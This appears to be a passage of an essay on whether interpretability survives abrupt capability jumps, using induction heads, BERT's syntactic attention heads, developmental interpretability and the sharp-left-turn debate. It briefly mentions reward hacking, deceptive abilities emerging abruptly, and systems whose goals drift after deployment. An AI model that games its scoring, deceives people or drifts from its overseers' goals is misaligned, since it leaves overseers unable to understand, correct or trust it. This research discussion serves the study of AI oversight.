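None of this meets Soares's first condition, which is about difficult concepts. Literal copying needs no concepts, because the head only has to recognise that two tokens are the same. So a tool could pass this test and still be useless on a system that reasons with unfamiliar concepts.

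The case can't test premise 4, because nobody was in a hurry. Olsson and colleagues saved their checkpoints and analysed them afterwards, and the models weren't doing anything in the meantime. A saved checkpoint doesn't change, so researchers can study it for as long as they need. After a jump during training, they run out of time only if the developer continues training the model or deploys it before anyone understands what has changed. That depends on the developer's decisions and on commercial pressure, and the induction heads case provides no evidence about either.

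The abrupt formation of induction heads produced a mechanism that people could understand, using tools that work both before and after the change. This one case shows that a sharp capability jump doesn't always make earlier understanding obsolete, but it is only weak evidence of how often other jumps would turn out the same way.

### How far the case can be stretched

Researchers understood the circuit only after it had formed, and nobody had predicted it by studying a model from before the change. The best reply to this concern is that they can now watch for the circuit in each new model, so it could surprise them only once. But if a dangerous ability first appears in the largest model anyone has trained, researchers will have no earlier run in which to study it.

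Induction heads also form early and do something simple. An ability such as deceiving people would probably appear later and draw on many existing mechanisms. Researchers have partly explained more complicated circuits, such as the one that completes mutated repeats in protein models, so people can make sense of more than a pair of heads. However, the protein study examined finished models, so it doesn't show whether a complex mechanism would be readable if it formed abruptly.

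Induction heads became famous partly because people could read them. Suppose that only 10 of 100 abrupt changes produce a readable mechanism, and that researchers publish explanations of 8 of those 10. Suppose they write about only 2 of the other 90, since it is hard to publish a paper about failing to understand something. Then 80% of the abrupt changes in the literature would be readable, although the true figure is 10%. Adding more success stories doesn't correct this, because they were selected in the same way.

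Anyone can see the bump in the training loss without understanding its cause. A researcher who decided in advance to investigate every such bump would have found this one in all of Olsson and colleagues' models with more than one layer, and could have read the circuit it produced in the smallest of them. This rule doesn't directly favour readable changes, but it may do so indirectly, because a simple, general operation like copying is more likely to show up in the average loss than a specialised skill. These models also all went through the same kind of change, so they amount to one case rather than thirty or so.

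The last limit is that the phase change happens within one training run, where the architecture stays the same and each checkpoint develops from the one before. A new generation of models starts from new random weights and may have a new architecture, so there is no reason to expect head 15 in layer 7 to do the same thing in the new model as in the old one.

How much carries over then depends on whether different models learn the same circuits. Olsson and colleagues quote an earlier comparison with anatomy. If every species had a completely unrelated body plan, people would seriously study only humans and a few domestic animals. Likewise, if every model had its own circuits, researchers would have to concentrate on a few important models and hope that they stopped changing every year. Induction is encouraging because the algorithm has turned up in several families of transformer and even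 in Mamba. However, Mamba has no attention heads, so researchers couldn't use the prefix-matching score, one of their main tools, and had to intervene on the model's internal activity instead.

Jumps can also happen after deployment. Olsson and colleagues warn that in-context learning can change a model's behaviour during use, without further training, which makes the model harder to predict after a long context. The induction circuit helps to explain this change, because the weights stay fixed and the same description of matching and copying applies to texts the model has never seen. That description is much less reassuring for a system that keeps updating its weights during use.

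### Syntax in BERT

We can find out whether induction heads are typical by looking at another abrupt change. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) studied how grammar is learned by BERT, a transformer that fills in hidden words using the text on both sides. (This is a different group from the Chen and colleagues who traced influential training examples.)

In "builds ugly nests", "ugly" describes "nests", and "nests" is the object of "builds". Some of BERT's attention heads specialise in grammatical links like these. One might attend from nouns to their adjectives, and another from objects to their verbs. Chen and colleagues call this syntactic attention structure. They measured it by checking how accurately the heads' attention picks out the word that each word grammatically depends on, using newspaper text that linguists had analysed.

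They located sudden changes by looking for the sharpest bend in a curve. If f(t) is some measurement at training step t, and Δ is a fixed number of steps, the bend is

[f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)]

For example, if accuracy at three evenly spaced checkpoints is 50%, 51% and 65%, the bend at the middle one is 14 − 1 = 13 points. Even a smooth curve has a sharpest bend, so this calculation can locate a jump but can't prove that there was one. The curves are better evidence of a jump. In each of three training runs, the loss fell steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps, and the syntactic heads appeared abruptly at the start of this drop. Shortly afterwards, the models improved on BLiMP, a benchmark that tests whether a model can choose the grammatical sentence from a pair. The jumps remained when Chen and colleagues used continuous measures instead of accuracy.

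The order suggests that the heads help with grammar, but the heads could also be a by-product of training. Across models with different random seeds, the strength of the structure didn't correlate with grammatical ability. Chen and colleagues therefore intervened during training by adding a term to the loss:

new loss = ordinary loss + λ × (attention between grammatically linked words)

A positive λ penalises this attention and suppresses the structure, while a negative λ promotes it. These are the averages over three runs after 100,000 steps. (That is about 13 billion tokens at their batch size and text length, although the paper gives 13 million.)

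| Syntactic structure | Loss | Accuracy on grammar | Score on other language tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 74% | 0.74 |
| Promoted throughout | 2.39 | 74% | 0.59 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 67% | 0.69 |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% | 0.74 |

Suppressing the structure made the models worse at grammar, and their grammatical ability no longer clearly showed a sudden improvement. But the suppressed models were still 17 points better than guessing, compared with 24 for ordinary ones, so Chen and colleagues go a little too far in concluding that the structure is necessary for handling complex grammar. They acknowledge that models eventually develop other ways to represent some of these abilities.

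The intervention is also broad, because it penalises attention between linked words whatever the model uses that attention for. Linked words are often close together, and Chen and colleagues suggest that early suppression pushes the model towards treating a text as an unordered collection of words. Some of the harm could therefore come from losing information about nearby words rather than about syntax.

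Promoting the recognisable structure made the models worse at everything except grammar, where it made no difference. Suppressing it briefly at the start lowered the loss slightly, though this advantage faded with longer training. Chen and colleagues think that an alternative strategy competes with the syntactic one. When they suppressed the structure throughout training, the loss dropped early, at around 6,000 steps, as if the model had found another way to improve. If they lifted the suppression well after that point, the syntactic heads never appeared abruptly. Lifting it during the early drop produced the worst models.

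A model's mechanisms can depend on what happened early in training, so two models with the same architecture and data may end up with different mechanisms. This adds to premise 2, and induction heads alone don't show it. A researcher who fully understood syntactic heads in ordinary BERT would have known much less about the models in which Chen and colleagues had suppressed them for a long time.

As evidence that readable jumps are common, the study helps only a little. It is a second abrupt change with a recognisable product, in a different kind of language model. But people understand the syntactic heads less well than the induction circuit. They know where the heads attend, and that interfering with this harms grammar. The study doesn't explain how a head identifies the right word or how later layers use what it finds. The selection problem also remains, because other researchers had already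 found such heads in finished models, and linguists had supplied the grammar to compare them with. Chen and colleagues knew what to look for before they started. (A third example is grokking, a delayed jump from memorising training data to generalising, which Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered in 2023 in transformers that learned modular addition, according to a course page by the Bau Lab.)

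Chen and colleagues also give a reason to expect early jumps to be unusually easy to read. Models tend to learn simple functions first, and people can recognise a structure only if it is fairly simple. Several measures of the model's complexity fell steeply just before the syntactic heads appeared, which fits this idea. If the idea is right, even a complete record of early jumps would be a poor guide to how readable later ones will be.

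### Sudden changes as places to look

Olsson and colleagues treat sudden changes as both a danger and an opportunity. They accept that abrupt changes in behaviour make it harder for researchers and society to prepare for future problems. One example they give is reward hacking, in which a system exploits flaws in how people score it, which can appear abruptly. But they also call the phase change a possible "Rosetta stone", because it links a visible feature of the loss curve to individual components of the model. They compare this to statistical physics, which explains temperature and pressure in terms of particles.

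Olsson and colleagues also used their understanding of the circuit to address a worry about in-context learning. Some people had feared that it might come from mesa-optimisation, in which a model develops its own internal process for pursuing an objective. Olsson and colleagues found no evidence of this, and in small models they could point to induction heads as the main mechanism. This is much less reassuring for large models, because nobody has shown the same there. Still, the example shows how understanding the circuit that a jump produces can help rule out a more alarming explanation of the jump.

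Developmental interpretability has turned this approach into a research programme. *Towards Developmental Interpretability* (Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues, 2023) sets out its main ideas and uses the 2022 work on induction heads as one of two main motivating examples. *Developmental Interpretability* (Hoogland, 2023) describes its aim as detecting, locating, interpreting and preventing the sudden onset of dangerous capabilities. The field is small, with the equivalent of 10 to 50 full-time researchers according to *Learning dynamics and developmental interpretability*, an entry in a review of safety research.

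The case for concentrating on sudden changes is that extrapolation fails at a jump. While a model changes slowly, people can watch its behaviour and extrapolate, so they most need to look inside the model when it changes suddenly. This approach works only if important changes leave traces that researchers can find. Detecting an unfamiliar mechanism from such a trace before it affected behaviour would strongly support the approach. A dangerous ability that formed without any detectable trace would count against it, as would small changes too numerous to study.

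### Doubts about the sharp left turn

Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher, argued in 2023 that human evolution gives no reason to expect a sharp left turn in AI. Animals learn a great deal during their lives, but nearly all of it is lost when they die. Humans began to pass on much of what they learned through culture, and progress became vastly faster than evolution alone had allowed. Pope thinks AI training has no such bottleneck left to remove, since language models already learn from humanity's accumulated writing. He still thinks progress could be rapid, for instance if AI systems do AI research or collect their own training data, but he expects it to be less abrupt and easier to handle.

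Pope therefore rejects much of the reasoning behind premise 1, at least for the enormous jump that Soares predicts. He also expects most alignment techniques to keep working as capabilities improve. He makes an exception for techniques that depend on a model's internal structure, including mechanistic interpretability, because different architectures probably contain different circuits. On premise 3, then, he is more pessimistic about interpretability than about other methods, which shows that someone can expect gradual progress without expecting findings to carry over.

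He also suggests a test that doesn't depend on settling the argument about evolution. Researchers would apply an alignment technique and a capability advance to the same model and measure whether the advance makes the technique less effective. They could test interpretability tools against changes in architecture in the same way. The work on Mamba is an informal start, and its result was mixed.

### A jump of a different kind

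Induction heads would probably not change Soares's mind, because by "sharp left turn" he means the arrival of a kind of general intelligence that humans have and chimpanzees lack. He says a technical understanding of intelligence that undermines his model could change his mind in time to be useful. So could seeing AI systems pass certain capability thresholds without a turn, though he can't specify the thresholds and only hopes to recognise them. Superintelligence without a turn would also convince him, but too late to matter. He doesn't count a language model's good answers to moral questions as much evidence either way, and he admits it is inconvenient for his view that most of the early warning he expects is evidence people already have.

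This makes his prediction hard to test and prevents either side from using ordinary training jumps as proof. If induction heads are too different from a sharp left turn to reassure anyone about it, then an alarming jump in a similarly small ability is also too different to confirm it.

In a review of the debate, *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, Byrnes (2025) describes the turn as the point at which AI systems become capable of open-ended autonomous learning. They would generate ideas, judge which ones make sense, and keep building on those that do. He compares this to locking mathematicians in a building for a month with pens and paper, after which they come out knowing more mathematics although nobody gave them new information. He wrote that publicly available models did not yet do this to any significant degree by themselves.

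Byrnes's argument doesn't require the turn to be sudden. He expects it to be more gradual than a single training run and mentions a transition of perhaps a couple of years. His concern is that such systems would keep encountering ideas and options that nobody had considered during testing, and might change what they want as a result. He welcomes interpretability before deployment but doesn't think it can give high confidence. He compares the problem to predicting people, since he has seen a great deal of human behaviour and can introspect, yet is very unsure what humanity will be like in the future. He thinks interpretability tools would make a much bigger difference if applied while the system runs, provided that people can supervise it that closely.

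If Byrnes is right, findings could go out of date even without premise 1. A system that keeps learning could gradually stop matching its description, without a jump that researchers would notice. Induction-head research offers a small example, in which individual heads changed roles long after the phase change. Researchers noticed because they had saved later checkpoints and repeated their tests on them. If a system learns during use, they would have to keep testing it after deployment.

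Byrnes says that observing language models from before the turn can't settle whether a system's good motivations would survive it. He would want to know exactly how a system learns by itself, and how its developers gave it that ability, before forming a strong opinion about whether its learning could stay confined to its assigned task. That question depends on the particular design, and people could begin studying it as soon as such a design exists.
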